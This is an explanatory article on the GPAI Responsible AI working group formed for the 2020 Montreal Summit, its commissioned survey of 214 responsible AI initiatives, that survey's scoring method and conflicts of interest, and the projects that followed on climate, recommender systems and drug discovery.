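# The Responsible AI working group at the GPAI Montreal Summit of 2020 and its first report

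## How the working group was formed and what it was asked to do

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative that 14 countries and the European Union launched on 15 June 2020 to promote the responsible development and use of AI. One of its four expert groups, the Working Group on the Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI, had about five months to prepare work for GPAI's first plenary, held during the Montreal Summit of December 2020. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who founded the Montreal institute Mila, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University in Paris. The group brought to the summit a short report of its own and a much longer study that it had commissioned from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy.

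### GPAI in 2020

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an international AI panel in 2018. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported at GPAI's launch that they had meant to model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The United States opposed the panel until May 2020 because it worried that such a body would set rigid standards or regulations. GPAI's other founders were the EU, Germany, Italy, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

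In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders pledged to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects. This was more modest than setting rules, and it limited what any working group could offer. GPAI's members later made that limit explicit in the revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), under which GPAI applies existing principles and leaves high-level norms and policy to others.

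The principles in question are the OECD AI Principles, which the member countries of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted on 22 May 2019. There are five, which GPAI lists among its own values. They call for:

- growth that benefits everyone, sustainable development and well-being
- fairness and respect for human rights and democratic values
- transparency, including explanations that people can understand
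- AI systems that are robust, secure and safe
- accountability of the people and organisations behind those systems

Countries that join GPAI commit to these values, as the OECD explained in *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*. The OECD also hosts GPAI's secretariat.

The working groups sat below a Council of ministers or their deputies, which had the final say, and a Steering Committee of government and non-government members, which drew up work plans. Two centres of expertise provided staff support, one in Paris at the French computing institute INRIA and one in Montreal, now known as CEIMIA. The Paris centre served the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, and the Montreal centre served those on data governance and responsible AI. The Government of Canada committed up to $10 million over five years to the Montreal centre. Much of the organisation was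 still being set up while the experts worked. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) thanked a task force that had spent the whole year setting it up and welcomed newly elected members of the Steering Committee.

Macron gave those remarks by video because the Montreal Summit took place online. The Montreal centre hosted it on 3 and 4 December 2020. GPAI's event page and the Canadian announcement carried by Canadian Manufacturing agree on these details, and both put the number of experts at the plenary above 200. Fourteen participants of ministerial rank attended from nine countries. In her opening speech on the second day, Joanna Shields, who chaired the plenary, noted that every working group had delivered a report.

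### The mandate

At its first meeting, the working group agreed on a mandate to "foster and contribute to the responsible development, use, and governance" of AI systems that put people at the centre, "in congruence with the UN Sustainable Development Goals". These goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, from ending poverty to climate action, that the UN's member states set in 2015 for 2030. GPAI's overall mission already included the SDGs, so the group did not choose this link freely.

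Tying the work to the SDGs widened its scope considerably. Responsible AI usually concerns the duties of the people who build and run AI systems, such as avoiding discrimination, explaining decisions and answering for harm. The SDGs added the use of AI against problems such as disease or climate change, which the co-chairs called "AI for social good". These uses dominated their longer-term plans. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*, a post on the OECD's blog, Bengio and Chatila (2020) wrote that by 2022–2023 the group would try to foster international mechanisms to match needs, expertise and funding for social good applications. The SDGs were probably also useful diplomatically, because GPAI hoped to attract low- and middle-income countries, which had already signed up to the goals.

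The SDGs do not cover the properties of an AI system itself, such as whether it works reliably on unfamiliar inputs, resists attack or stays under its operators' control. Those concerns could enter the mandate only through the OECD AI Principles, and to some extent they did. The co-chairs' brief for the first project included tools for certifying, assessing and auditing AI systems, and safety and robustness came first in its list of metrics. The mandate therefore left room for safety work but did not give it a goal of its own. When the group planned five internal committees that November, it matched four of them to a numbered SDG, but not the fifth, which covered governance and auditing.

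Military AI is a clearer omission. The 2022 terms of reference exclude national defence from GPAI's work, although fear of AI in warfare was one of the worries behind the original Franco-Canadian proposal and one of the group's members, Wanda Muñoz, was a consultant on humanitarian disarmament.

### The members

By the end of November 2020 the group had 30 members working in 17 countries, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Fourteen came from technical fields such as machine learning, and 16 from the social and human sciences, which ranged from economics and philosophy to journalism. Women made up 40%. Universities and other academic bodies employed 63% of the members, companies 17%, non-profits 13% and the public sector 7%. The group's size was ordinary for GPAI, whose Data Governance group had 27 experts and Innovation & Commercialization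 group had 30.

Five of the group's 30 members (17%) came from industry. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind worked at two of the leading AI laboratories of the day, and Clark went on to co-found a third, Anthropic, in 2021. Francesca Rossi worked at IBM Research, David Sadek at the French defence and electronics company Thales, and Dyan Gibbens at the drone company Trumbull Unmanned. The academics included Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, known for formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended, and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, known for research on responsible AI.

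Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of seven observers, who included people from the OECD and UNESCO. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and was by then one of the most prominent academics warning that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), co-chairs can invite observers to fill gaps in a group's expertise. Under the 2022 terms, observers may speak at meetings but have no part in decisions. If this was also true in 2020, Russell had no part in the group's decisions, although he was the person in it most identified with the control of advanced AI. GPAI's later membership list shows Russell as a full expert and Rossi as co-chair.

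GPAI's founders designated the members, except those whom UNESCO recommended. Members acted "with full independence", and GPAI's rule was that experts represent neither their country nor their employer. This independence of opinion was valuable, but governments still controlled most appointments. Experts could not nominate themselves until 2021, when GPAI admitted 15 self-nominated experts.

Each of the 14 founding countries had at least one expert in the working group, and 27 of the 30 members worked in those countries. Two more worked in the Netherlands and Sweden, which belong to the EU, also a founding member. Only the remaining member, in Argentina, worked outside the founders' territory, and no member worked in Africa.

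The group acknowledged most of these imbalances. It wanted more women, a better spread across sectors, and more participating countries and organisations, especially from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

### From July to December

GPAI introduced the co-chairs on 7 July 2020. Canada and France had invited them, and the press had named Bengio as early as June. The members first met online on 31 July. At a second meeting on 25 August, they chose as their first project a review of existing work in responsible AI, to find gaps and avoid duplication. The review had three parts: a catalogue of initiatives, an analysis of the promising ones, and recommendations for new ones.

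This was a lot to ask of volunteers. GPAI later said it expected experts to contribute six to eight hours a month, and the summit was barely three months away. The group decided to hire a consultant and published a call for proposals in September, with bids due on the 20th. Members' networks helped to spread the call. On 10 September, ORSNZ, New Zealand's operations research society, posted a note about it from someone who had recently become involved with GPAI.

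Nine proposals came in. A project steering committee of nine volunteers from the working group, separate from GPAI's own Steering Committee, judged them in two rounds on 24 and 28 September and chose The Future Society, whose work it then supervised. Chatila and Rossi sat on the project committee, but Clark, Kohli, Kwiatkowska and Dignum did not. The group did not name the other bidders or give the price in its report.

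The Future Society then had eight weeks. Its team met the project steering committee on 2 October and presented its plan to the whole group on 5 October, at the third meeting. It had a draft ready for the fourth meeting, on 27 October. In early November it ran three discussion sessions, each timed for a different time zone, and it showed a nearly final version at the fifth meeting on 16 November. It delivered the study on 23 November, ten days before the summit. The acknowledgements in The Future Society's *Areas for future action in responsible AI* also list seven interviews, one questionnaire and more than 400 comments on shared drafts. Members therefore had a real chance to influence the text but much less chance to test it, since only four weeks separated the first draft from the finished study.

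In July GPAI's task force had invited the working group to form a subgroup on AI and pandemic response, which reported to the working group. Alice Oh, a member of the working group, and Paul Suetens, a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, co-chaired the 21-member subgroup. The subgroup ran its own tender, received five bids and on 5 October also chose The Future Society, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020). The Future Society delivered both groups' studies on the same day. GPAI merged the subgroup into the working group in February 2022.

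### Two documents

Both of the texts that came out of this process sometimes go by the name of the group's first report.

| | Working group report | Commissioned study |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* | *Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem* |
| Author | The working group | The Future Society (a project team of eight) |
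| Length | About 13 pages | 92 pages |
| Date | November 2020 | Delivered 23 November 2020; GPAI lists it under December |
| Content | Members, mandate, working process, plans for 2021 and after | Catalogue of initiatives, analysis of 30 of them, recommendations |
| Disclaimer | Personal opinions of GPAI's experts | Opinions of the authors alone |

The study was written in 2020, but the OECD's web page for it is dated 18 May 2025, after GPAI and the OECD joined forces in July 2024. A citation to a 2025 report by The Future Society under this title refers to the 2020 text.

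The study's authorship is less clear than the table suggests. In their foreword, Bengio and Chatila wrote that The Future Society "acted independently from the working group" while consulting its members. The Future Society called the study "a product of collective intelligence" and credited the wider group with input and collaboration. Nine members supervised the work and debated the final recommendations with The Future Society before it delivered them, so its independence was limited. The foreword is still the better guide to who endorsed what. The study's nine recommendations are advice to the working group, and they became the group's position only where its members adopted them in the shorter report. Even there, the members spoke as individual experts, since that report's disclaimer separates their opinions from those of GPAI, the OECD and the member governments.

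## How the commissioned study surveyed and filtered 214 initiatives

For its review, The Future Society first catalogued 214 responsible AI initiatives, then used scoring to narrow them to 30. The catalogue was decent work for the time available. The scoring is harder to rely on because it gave more weight to diversity than to results, and because The Future Society had helped run two of the 30 selected projects.

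### Building the catalogue

The team started from three inventories of AI principles and ethics guidelines, which Jobin, Zeng, Fjeld and their respective colleagues had published in 2019 and 2020. It added the working group's background papers and its own earlier mapping of the field, looked for initiatives in countries that were still badly underrepresented, and asked the group's members what was missing. It then used websites, news coverage and literature to fill in details such as each initiative's sector, target audience, country of origin and starting date.

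The study defined an "initiative" broadly, as any deliberate attempt to create formal or informal mechanisms that affect how people in some community behave. This definition draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on institutions. A law, a software tool, a yearly conference and an organisation each count as one initiative, so the OECD AI Principles count as much in the totals as a plan to screen diabetics for eye disease in three Mexican hospitals.

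The Future Society sorted the entries into three categories:

- AI and ethics (120 initiatives) covers texts that describe the future people should aim for, such as ethical guidelines and codes of conduct. One example is the Council of Europe's charter on the use of AI in courts.
- AI and governance (117) covers the means of getting there, such as standards, audits, certification and risk assessments. Japan's guidelines on managing the quality of machine learning products belong here.
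- AI and social good (52) covers applied projects that explicitly serve the SDGs. Open Kinyarwanda, for instance, collects voice recordings in Rwanda's official language so that developers can build speech technology for it.

These figures add up to 289 because an initiative could belong to more than one category. The study counts 179 separate initiatives under ethics or governance, which implies that 58 had both labels and that 17 of the 52 social good projects also had at least one of them. The boundaries between categories were not firm. For example, UNICEF's *AI for Children* project appears under ethics and social good in the study's summary table, but under governance and social good in its own profile.

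In their brief, Bengio and Chatila had asked mostly for practical tools and applied projects, so it is a little odd that ethics became the largest category and social good by far the smallest. This is probably because the team's starting inventories were collections of principles.

The study's use of inventories from 2019 and early 2020 as a starting point also complicates its main finding about trends. On average, the ethics initiatives began in April 2018, the governance ones in November 2018 and the social good ones in February 2019. The Future Society concluded that the field had moved from principles to practice and then to applied projects. That is plausible, but the ten-month gap is small, and the inventories would mostly have supplied older statements of principle. The team had to find many of the applied projects by other routes, which may have turned up newer ones.

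### Where the initiatives came from

The 214 initiatives came from 38 countries and regions. Europe and North America accounted for over 58% of them, and Africa for three (1.4%). Emerging and developing economies other than China had 19, of which 14 were social good projects. The other five made up 3% of the 179 initiatives in ethics and governance. The Future Society warned that this imbalance could hold back the adoption of responsible AI for social good in those economies.

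Some of the gap reflects who was looking. The study names three limitations of its catalogue, and all of them bear on this finding:

- The backgrounds of the team and of the working group's members probably influenced which regions the catalogue underrepresents.
- The team covered eight languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Japanese and Spanish), and large gaps remained for African, Arabic, Central and Eastern European and South-East Asian initiatives.
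- The deadline left only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began.

The study also states that the catalogue is not comprehensive and proposes extending it by asking people around the world for more entries. Even so, the broad picture is probably accurate. If the team had missed four out of every five African initiatives, adding the missing 12 would raise Africa's share only to about 7%.

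### From 214 to 30

The shortlist was meant to pick out promising initiatives and to sample a good spread of regions and approaches. The Future Society built both aims into a single scoring system of four criteria and 23 indicators.

| Criterion (scored 0 to 5) | Number of indicators | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives | 5 | Geographical scope, interdisciplinary team, collaboration across sectors and regions |
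| Diversity and inclusiveness | 7 | Country of origin, make-up of the core team, inclusion of marginalised groups |
| Effectiveness and alignment with the SDGs and OECD AI Principles | 5 | Clear objectives, ability to achieve them, number of SDGs served |
| Maturity and potential for adoption | 6 | Stage of development, current use, scalability, budget |

The filter then worked in three steps:

1. The team scored every initiative on the first two criteria only, for a total out of 10. It excluded anything below 7, which left 64.
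2. It researched those 64 more closely and scored them on all four criteria, for a total out of 20. It kept only those above 15, which left 35.
3. It went down the list from the highest score and removed any initiative that was too similar to a higher-scoring one in country, sector, category, organisation and so on. This left 30.

The figure of 214 is slightly misleading. According to a footnote, the catalogue held 207 initiatives when scoring started on 22 October 2020 and grew to 214 by 11 November. The first round therefore removed 143 initiatives, and the seven added later seem never to have been considered.

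The order of the steps could affect whether an initiative passed. Suppose a small team in one rich country built a tool for auditing hiring software, and it scored 4 for its fit with GPAI and 2 for inclusiveness. Its total of 6 would eliminate it before anyone scored its effectiveness. If the tool worked extremely well and companies everywhere used it, it would have earned 5 on each of the other two criteria, for a total of 16, which was enough to pass the second round.

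The thresholds also made a low score matter more on some criteria than on others. A score of 1 for inclusiveness eliminated an initiative, since even a perfect 5 for fit would bring the first total only to 6. An initiative with 1 for effectiveness could still pass if it had full marks on everything else.

Screening in this way was defensible. The team had eight weeks for the entire study and could not have researched 207 initiatives in depth, and it was sensible to check each initiative's fit with GPAI early. But the catalogue already recorded each initiative's stage of development, so the team could have included a rough maturity score in the first round with little extra work.

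The filter produced a more varied list. Only seven of the 30 initiatives appear under Europe or North America, against five under Asia, three under Latin America, two under Africa and two under Oceania. But the other 11 are classed as "cross-regional", and they include the OECD's principles, UNESCO's planned recommendation on AI ethics and a programme of the US-based Partnership on AI. One of the two African entries belongs to Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company based in Hong Kong. The last step was not very strict either, since two programmes from the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' association, made the list.

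### What the scores measured

The Future Society adapted its indicators from methods for evaluating development aid, particularly those in a World Bank guide. These methods distinguish between what goes into a project (inputs), what its staff do (activities), what they directly produce (outputs) and what changes as a result (outcomes). The Future Society classified 15 of the 23 indicators as measures of inputs or activities, six as measures of outputs and two as measures of outcomes.

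In practice the framework measured no outcomes, even with its two outcome indicators. One was a label for the initiative's category, and the other was a forecast of its potential to benefit marginalised groups or countries in the Global South.

The study explains this by noting that most of the initiatives were still under way and had no final results yet, and that evaluators find it notoriously hard to attribute outcomes to a particular project, even in development aid, where they have had much more practice. This reasoning seems right for 2020, but it means a high score identified a well-designed and well-connected initiative, whether or not it had achieved anything.

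The profiles of the 30 winners support this. The study lists "unclear impact" among the challenges of the *AI for SDGs Think Tank*, a Chinese online repository, and notes that nobody yet knew whether or how governments had used UNICEF's guidance. Under effectiveness, the profile of Insilico's African project repeats the company's suggestion that its AI could halve the costs of medical treatment within a couple of years. The Mexican eye-disease project is one of the few with measured performance. Its models caught 80–89% of cases, meeting the 80% target, but correctly cleared only 85–92% of healthy patients, below the 95% target.

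Much of the information also came from the initiatives themselves. The team sent a questionnaire to all 30 shortlisted initiatives and got further information from 25. Some answers seem to have gone into the profiles with little editing, since the profile of IEEE's ethics initiative contains the phrase "an organization of our size". The questionnaire came too late to affect the scores, but the profiles were part of the evidence for the study's nine recommendations.

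### What a correlation of 0.36 can show

The study's one statistical check on its filter compared the first-round scores with the second-round scores and found a Pearson correlation of 0.36. This measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The Future Society took the positive correlation as a reason for confidence in the first-round scores, and the fact that it was below 1 as a sign that the extra research had been worthwhile.

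The correlation is limited evidence because only the 64 initiatives that passed the quick first filter received a second score. The main danger of such a filter is that it rejects good initiatives, and the correlation contains no information about how the 143 rejected initiatives would have done.

The two scores also overlap, because fit with GPAI and inclusiveness made up all of the first and half of the second. Some positive correlation was therefore likely even if first-round scores were unrelated to effectiveness or maturity. If the four criteria vary independently and by the same amount, and the scores for the first two criteria carry over unchanged into the second round, this overlap alone produces a correlation of √(2/4), or about 0.71.

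The actual figure is about half that, which isn't clear evidence against the first round. All 64 initiatives that passed it had first scores between 7 and 10, and correlations usually shrink when one of the scores varies so little. The team also rescored the shared criteria with more indicators and better information, which would have changed the totals. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

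Two easy tests would have been more informative. The team could have put 20 randomly chosen rejected initiatives through the full second round to see how many would have passed. It could also have correlated the first scores with effectiveness and maturity alone. The study reports neither test, nor any check on whether two people would have given the same initiative the same score. It also doesn't include scores for individual initiatives, although it links to an online document about the framework.

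### Who had a stake in the shortlist

At least eight of the 30 shortlisted initiatives had ties to organisations whose people wrote, supervised or advised on the study.

| Shortlisted initiative | Organisation behind it | Connection to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery (AIMS) | The Future Society and three partners | Author |
| Global Governance of AI Roundtable | World Government Summit, with The Future Society as an organiser | Author |
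| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | Francesca Rossi, project steering committee |
| Montréal Declaration | Université de Montréal | Yoshua Bengio, co-chair; Catherine Régis, project steering committee |
| Review of Online Targeting | The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Roger Taylor, member |
| AI Commons | AI Commons | Amir Banifatemi, observer |
| Recommendation on AI | OECD | Karine Perset, observer |
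| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Cédric Wachholz, observer |

Most of these ties are unsurprising. Governments had picked prominent people for the working group, who tend to work for organisations with well-known initiatives, and any sensible list from 2020 would have included the OECD's principles. Nothing in the study suggests that Rossi or Taylor, for example, pushed for their employers' work. The pass rates of initiatives with and without such ties can't be compared, because nobody published the ties of those that failed. The OECD did have a built-in advantage, because alignment with the OECD AI Principles was an indicator and its own entry consisted of those principles.

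The Future Society's own projects raise a more serious concern because its team ran the scoring. AIMS, a tool that reads companies' statements about keeping slavery out of their supply chains, launched in June 2020. It was still a prototype that autumn, yet it scored above 15 out of 20 on a scale that included maturity. The study discloses the connection on page 59, where its profile of AIMS names The Future Society as one of four organisations behind the project.

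The connection to the Roundtable, a yearly meeting in Dubai on AI governance, is much harder to see. The study names the World Government Summit as the organisation responsible and mentions The Future Society only in a list of participating institutes, as "TFS". The Future Society wrote in *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), a workshop proposal to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, that it had "led the organisation of the first roundtable". It described a smaller role in a press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), writing that the organisers had invited its AI Initiative to contribute. The release quotes The Future Society's president, Nicolas Miailhe, who was later research director of the commissioned study. *The Future Society*, a profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, lists the organisation as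 an organiser of the Roundtable in 2018 and 2019.

The study contains no conflict-of-interest statement and no record of anyone stepping aside when the team scored one of its own projects. The project steering committee provided some protection by guiding the method and commenting during the filtering, but two of its nine members, Rossi and Régis, worked for organisations with entries on the list. GPAI later adopted a rule, in its 2022 terms of reference, requiring experts and observers to declare that they have no conflict of interest and to avoid even apparent ones, though the rule does not mention hired consultants. The Future Society could have avoided the problem by leaving its two projects out of the scoring, and a sample of 28 would have served the working group just as well.

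## How the group chose its projects and what became of them

The Future Society drew nine recommendations for the working group from its profiles of the 30 shortlisted initiatives and sorted them into four areas for action. The group acted mostly on one recommendation, to set up committees on pressing global problems, an idea the co-chairs had raised before the study had any findings. The group settled on four themes, and all but education became projects.

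### Four areas and nine recommendations

| Area for action | Recommendations to the working group |
|---|---|
| Direct resources to the most pressing global issues | 1. Build a systematic process for identifying those issues<br>2. Create committees to work on them |
| Design initiatives for impact | 3. Agree on a common taxonomy and an international measurement system<br>4. Develop a method for assessing impact |
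| Strengthen the ecosystem | 5. Create a committee on governance<br>6. Help initiatives to coordinate<br>7. Build policymakers' capacity to govern AI |
| Champion diversity and inclusion | 8. Develop and spread good practices<br>9. Work with bodies such as the WHO and UNESCO to gather views from marginalised groups and the Global South |

To identify pressing issues, The Future Society proposed four tests:

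- **Impact:** Is there a strong global need, for example because a market failure keeps companies from solving the problem?
- **Urgency:** Is there a window of opportunity, or a high cost of delay?
- **Feasibility:** Can AI help safely and at a reasonable cost?
- **Relevance:** Is an international body like GPAI well placed to act?

It suggested that the group's members repeat this exercise periodically, perhaps every year. The tests are sensible, and the last two are useful because they let experts conclude that a serious problem doesn't need AI, or doesn't need GPAI. But they had no scores or weights, so two experts could use them to defend quite different lists. The Future Society wrote that its four initial themes had already been "considered relevant" under these tests, but it did not publish the assessment. It had screened individual initiatives much more formally.

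In GPAI's working group report, the experts called three of the four areas "especially pertinent". They left out the one on designing initiatives for impact without explaining why. They took up four recommendations from the other three: the thematic committees, the governance committee, good practices on inclusion, and partnerships to gather representative views. They put off the work on inclusion to the medium and long term.

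The omission matters because The Future Society had found that many initiatives lacked clear measures of progress or a clear account of how their activities would lead to results, and the working group was about to start projects that might have the same weakness. The group wanted the governance committee to look at metrics, but these were for evaluating AI systems and would not show whether the group's own projects worked. One possible reason for the omission is that the OECD was already developing a taxonomy of AI systems, and the group wanted to avoid duplication.

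### The four themes

The group said it would focus on areas where markets and government policies were failing to achieve the SDGs or other key objectives. It proposed a committee for each of four themes:

- **Drug discovery and open science (SDG 3, health).** Commercial research neglects some of the medicines that public health most needs. The committee would work out how AI could contribute to open and equitable drug discovery, how to organise the research, and which licensing terms would favour poor and contributing countries.
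- **Climate change (SDG 13, climate action).** AI can help to cut emissions, but it also has an environmental cost. The committee would develop practical collaborations on climate and better ways to evaluate the footprint of machine learning. The Future Society's version also covered biodiversity.
- **Education (SDG 4, quality education).** AI could support teachers and lifelong learning, but perhaps only in rich countries or schools. The committee would define collaborative projects on the benefits, on fair access and on training students to use AI responsibly.
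- **Social media (SDG 16, peace, justice and strong institutions).** Platforms and advertisers can use AI to manipulate people. The committee would write principles and tools to separate acceptable from unacceptable manipulation, then help to develop AI that detects fake news or bias.

Some of these briefs left much more undecided than others. The drug discovery brief identified a specific economic failure and the kind of rule that might correct it. The education brief covered school management, teaching, assessment, lifelong learning and more, but did not specify which problem to work on first.

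### Drug discovery and the market for antibiotics

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so medicine needs a steady supply of new ones. Yet doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep it effective, and patients who need it usually take it for days or weeks rather than years. A company paid per dose therefore sells little of it. If a new antibiotic costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $40 million a year, after production costs, for ten years, the company loses $600 million, even if the drug saves thousands of lives.

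The Future Society overstated the harm when it wrote that this market failure would lead to over 10 million deaths a year by 2050. The UN expert group it cited gave 10 million as the most alarming scenario for all drug-resistant diseases if nobody acted, and unprofitable research is only one cause of resistance.

AI can make the early stages of research cheaper, for instance by predicting which molecules are likely to kill a bacterium, so that chemists have fewer to test. If this saved the company in the example above $100 million, the company would still lose $500 million, because clinical trials would cost as much as before and sales would still be low. Better algorithms alone were not enough, so the group wanted the committee to consider licensing and data as well.

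The group proposed that governments fund the research internationally and agree "rules of engagement" with the companies or public bodies that carried it out. The rules would cover data sharing, standards for sharing information and licensing, though the group did not draft any. The reasoning was probably that public money reduces what a company has to earn back from sales, so funders can demand licences in exchange that make the drug affordable in poorer countries. Shared data would let other teams train their own models, and could include results on failed compounds, which companies have little commercial reason to publish.

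However, such rules do not pay for clinical trials. If the public contribution is too small, cheap licensing could even make the problem worse by lowering the revenue a company can expect.

The drug discovery project later addressed this gap. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), the project's leaders advised governments to offer financial incentives for promising drugs when companies had too little commercial reason to fund the trials. They also recommended public funding for neglected areas of research, support for building AI skills in the drug industry, and procurement programmes to turn academic prototypes into industrial ones. Under their proposal, governments would coordinate these measures internationally, low- and middle-income countries would pay low prices, and a permanent non-profit organisation would manage the joint projects.

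The project team asked people in government, industry, health organisations and venture capital for feedback. Companies liked open data in principle, but often had to build their own datasets because existing ones were out of date or unsuitable. Venture capital firms work on shorter timescales than drug development requires. The team also heard that countries in the Global South often supplied data without sharing in the benefits, which is a good reason to negotiate data and licensing rules together.

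The topic does well on the study's four tests, especially relevance. No country can keep the benefits of slower drug resistance to itself, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay. An international body could help them commit together. But GPAI did not have the money to fund drug development, so the project could only advise those who had it.

### Did the survey produce these choices?

Bengio and Chatila, the co-chairs, raised the possibility of internal committees on 5 October 2020, more than two weeks before The Future Society started scoring initiatives and about three weeks before it presented its first draft. On 8 November, about two weeks before The Future Society delivered the final study, they asked members which of five named committees they would like to join.

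The Future Society wrote that the working group had identified the themes as initial priorities. The working group wrote that the themes followed from "initial discussions" and from the preliminary recommendations in The Future Society's study.

The group's timeline does not show which themes came up on 5 October, so the first draft could have influenced the list. But the survey gives little reason to choose these four themes over others. The Future Society had selected the 30 initiatives partly for variety, so they are a poor guide to which problems the field neglects. It counted how many initiatives addressed each SDG, but did not use the counts to rank possible themes or explain why it had rejected others. Its clearest link between the survey and the committees was to name an existing initiative that each committee could learn from. For education, this was *Elements of AI*, a series of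 free online courses.

The members probably brought most of the themes themselves, and the study added a rationale and more detail. The group openly considered personal interest, describing the themes as ones that its members were "willing to explore". This is reasonable for volunteers, who do better work on subjects they care about, but interest is not among the four tests. The survey had a clearer influence on the advice about inclusion, which follows from how few initiatives it found in Africa and other poorer regions.

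### From committees to projects

Governments had a say in the next projects through the group's discussions with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council. The group then selected two projects for 2021, one on climate and one on social media. It pursued drug discovery jointly with the pandemic subgroup, as GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) explains. Neither the governance committee nor the education committee got a project that year.

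**Climate.** Chatila led this project with Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, who had earlier recommended the committee he now helped run. With two specialist organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, the project produced a roadmap for governments in 2021. The roadmap recommended supporting useful applications such as forecasting solar power or spotting deforestation in satellite images. It also urged governments to consider the climate when they regulate, fund or buy AI, because AI can raise emissions through its uses as well as its electricity consumption. Its other recommendations concerned skills, standards and the capacity to evaluate projects.

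In 2022 the group worked with the OECD on a report about measuring AI's environmental footprint. One problem they identified was that computing for AI is hard to separate from other computing. The group also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies that wanted to use AI, and started work on biodiversity. These documents are practical, but the group's reports for 2021 and 2022 contain no figures on how many governments or companies used them.

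**Social media.** Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and Kate Hannah led the most ambitious project. It concerned recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what appears in each user's feed based on what that user has engaged with before. The feed also influences what the user engages with next, so in theory the system could gradually lead people towards extreme content.

Existing studies disagreed about whether this happens, with some finding substantial harmful effects, some finding small ones and others finding none. The project team blamed the studies' methods, because nearly all the studies came from researchers outside the companies, who could not change the algorithm and so could not properly test its effects. The companies can run such tests, and they routinely give different versions of a recommender system to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave, though mostly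 to measure engagement.

The team proposed that governments ask companies to run the same kind of experiment in the public interest, to see how recommender systems affect users' relationship with terrorist and violent extremist content. Companies would reveal the effects of their algorithms but not the code or users' personal data. The commissioned study had proposed something similar, with independent research on platforms' algorithms and pressure on companies to be more open about them. The working group had left out both ideas when it described the committee's likely work in 2020.

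New Zealand was the case study. Its government invited one company to take part in 2021, building on the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. A pilot of the kind the team had advocated was announced in 2022. It involved the governments of the United States and New Zealand, Twitter and Microsoft, and would test privacy software from another organisation, OpenMined.

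The agreement to run a pilot was a considerable achievement for a group of volunteers, although the Christchurch Call deserves much of the credit. In November 2022, however, the project's first aim for the following year was still to "build a collaboration with a social media company" for its experiment. The team also politely complained that companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to the discussions, although the questions were for engineers.

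The project was still running in 2024. By then it also covered AI-generated content and the classifiers platforms use to block or demote harmful posts, with a pilot on political hate speech in India, according to the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page.

The group's 2021 report listed the education committee but named no leaders, members or output for it. The 2022 report no longer listed the committee, again without explanation. By then, GPAI's Council had set climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights as its three priorities. Education did not fit directly into any of them, and the committee's broad brief probably also counted against it.

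Bengio and Alice Oh led the drug discovery project, which produced the six recommendations described above. The group's plan for 2023 continued the climate and social media projects but not this one. It proposed new projects on diversity and gender equality, a test environment for public procurement of AI, and a fund to help responsible AI systems spread.

Looking back in 2022, the group described a three-year cycle for its projects: one year to define the issues, one to study them in more depth and one for partnerships and implementation. Drug discovery dropped out of the plan just before its third year, when the practical work was supposed to start.

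### A new co-chair and a merger with the OECD

Bengio was still co-chair in November 2021. By November 2022 Catherine Régis, a law professor from the project steering committee, had taken over. In its 2022 report, GPAI gave no reason for the change. Bengio remained a member of the group, which had meanwhile grown from 35 experts to 64, partly by absorbing the pandemic subgroup.

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. According to a concept note (GPAI, 2024), they extended the arrangement by six months and considered either keeping GPAI's structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or combining GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI and keeping the GPAI name. They chose the second option in March 2024, partly to reduce costs and duplication.

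Ministers announced the result at a meeting in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024. In their declaration, they promised OECD and GPAI countries "equal footing" (GPAI, 2024). The OECD put the combined membership at 44 (OECD, 2024).

The concept note also provided for merging GPAI's experts and working groups with the OECD's expert network. This gave experts a more direct route to governments but somewhat reduced their independence. The working group's 2020 report appeared as the personal opinions of its authors. Under the new arrangement, member governments must approve experts' work before it can carry the GPAI name, and working group co-chairs attend the Plenary, the main decision-making body, as non-voting observers.

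In 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries plus the EU, and over 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Its centres in Montreal and Paris were still operating, along with a newer one in Tokyo. The Responsible AI Working Group has probably stopped publishing under its own name. The OECD has kept the group's page online, but in mid-2026 the newest documents there were from 3 December 2024. They included a guide to using AI for net zero, the social media work and studies of pandemic models, but nothing on education or drug discovery.

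### How much influence did GPAI have?

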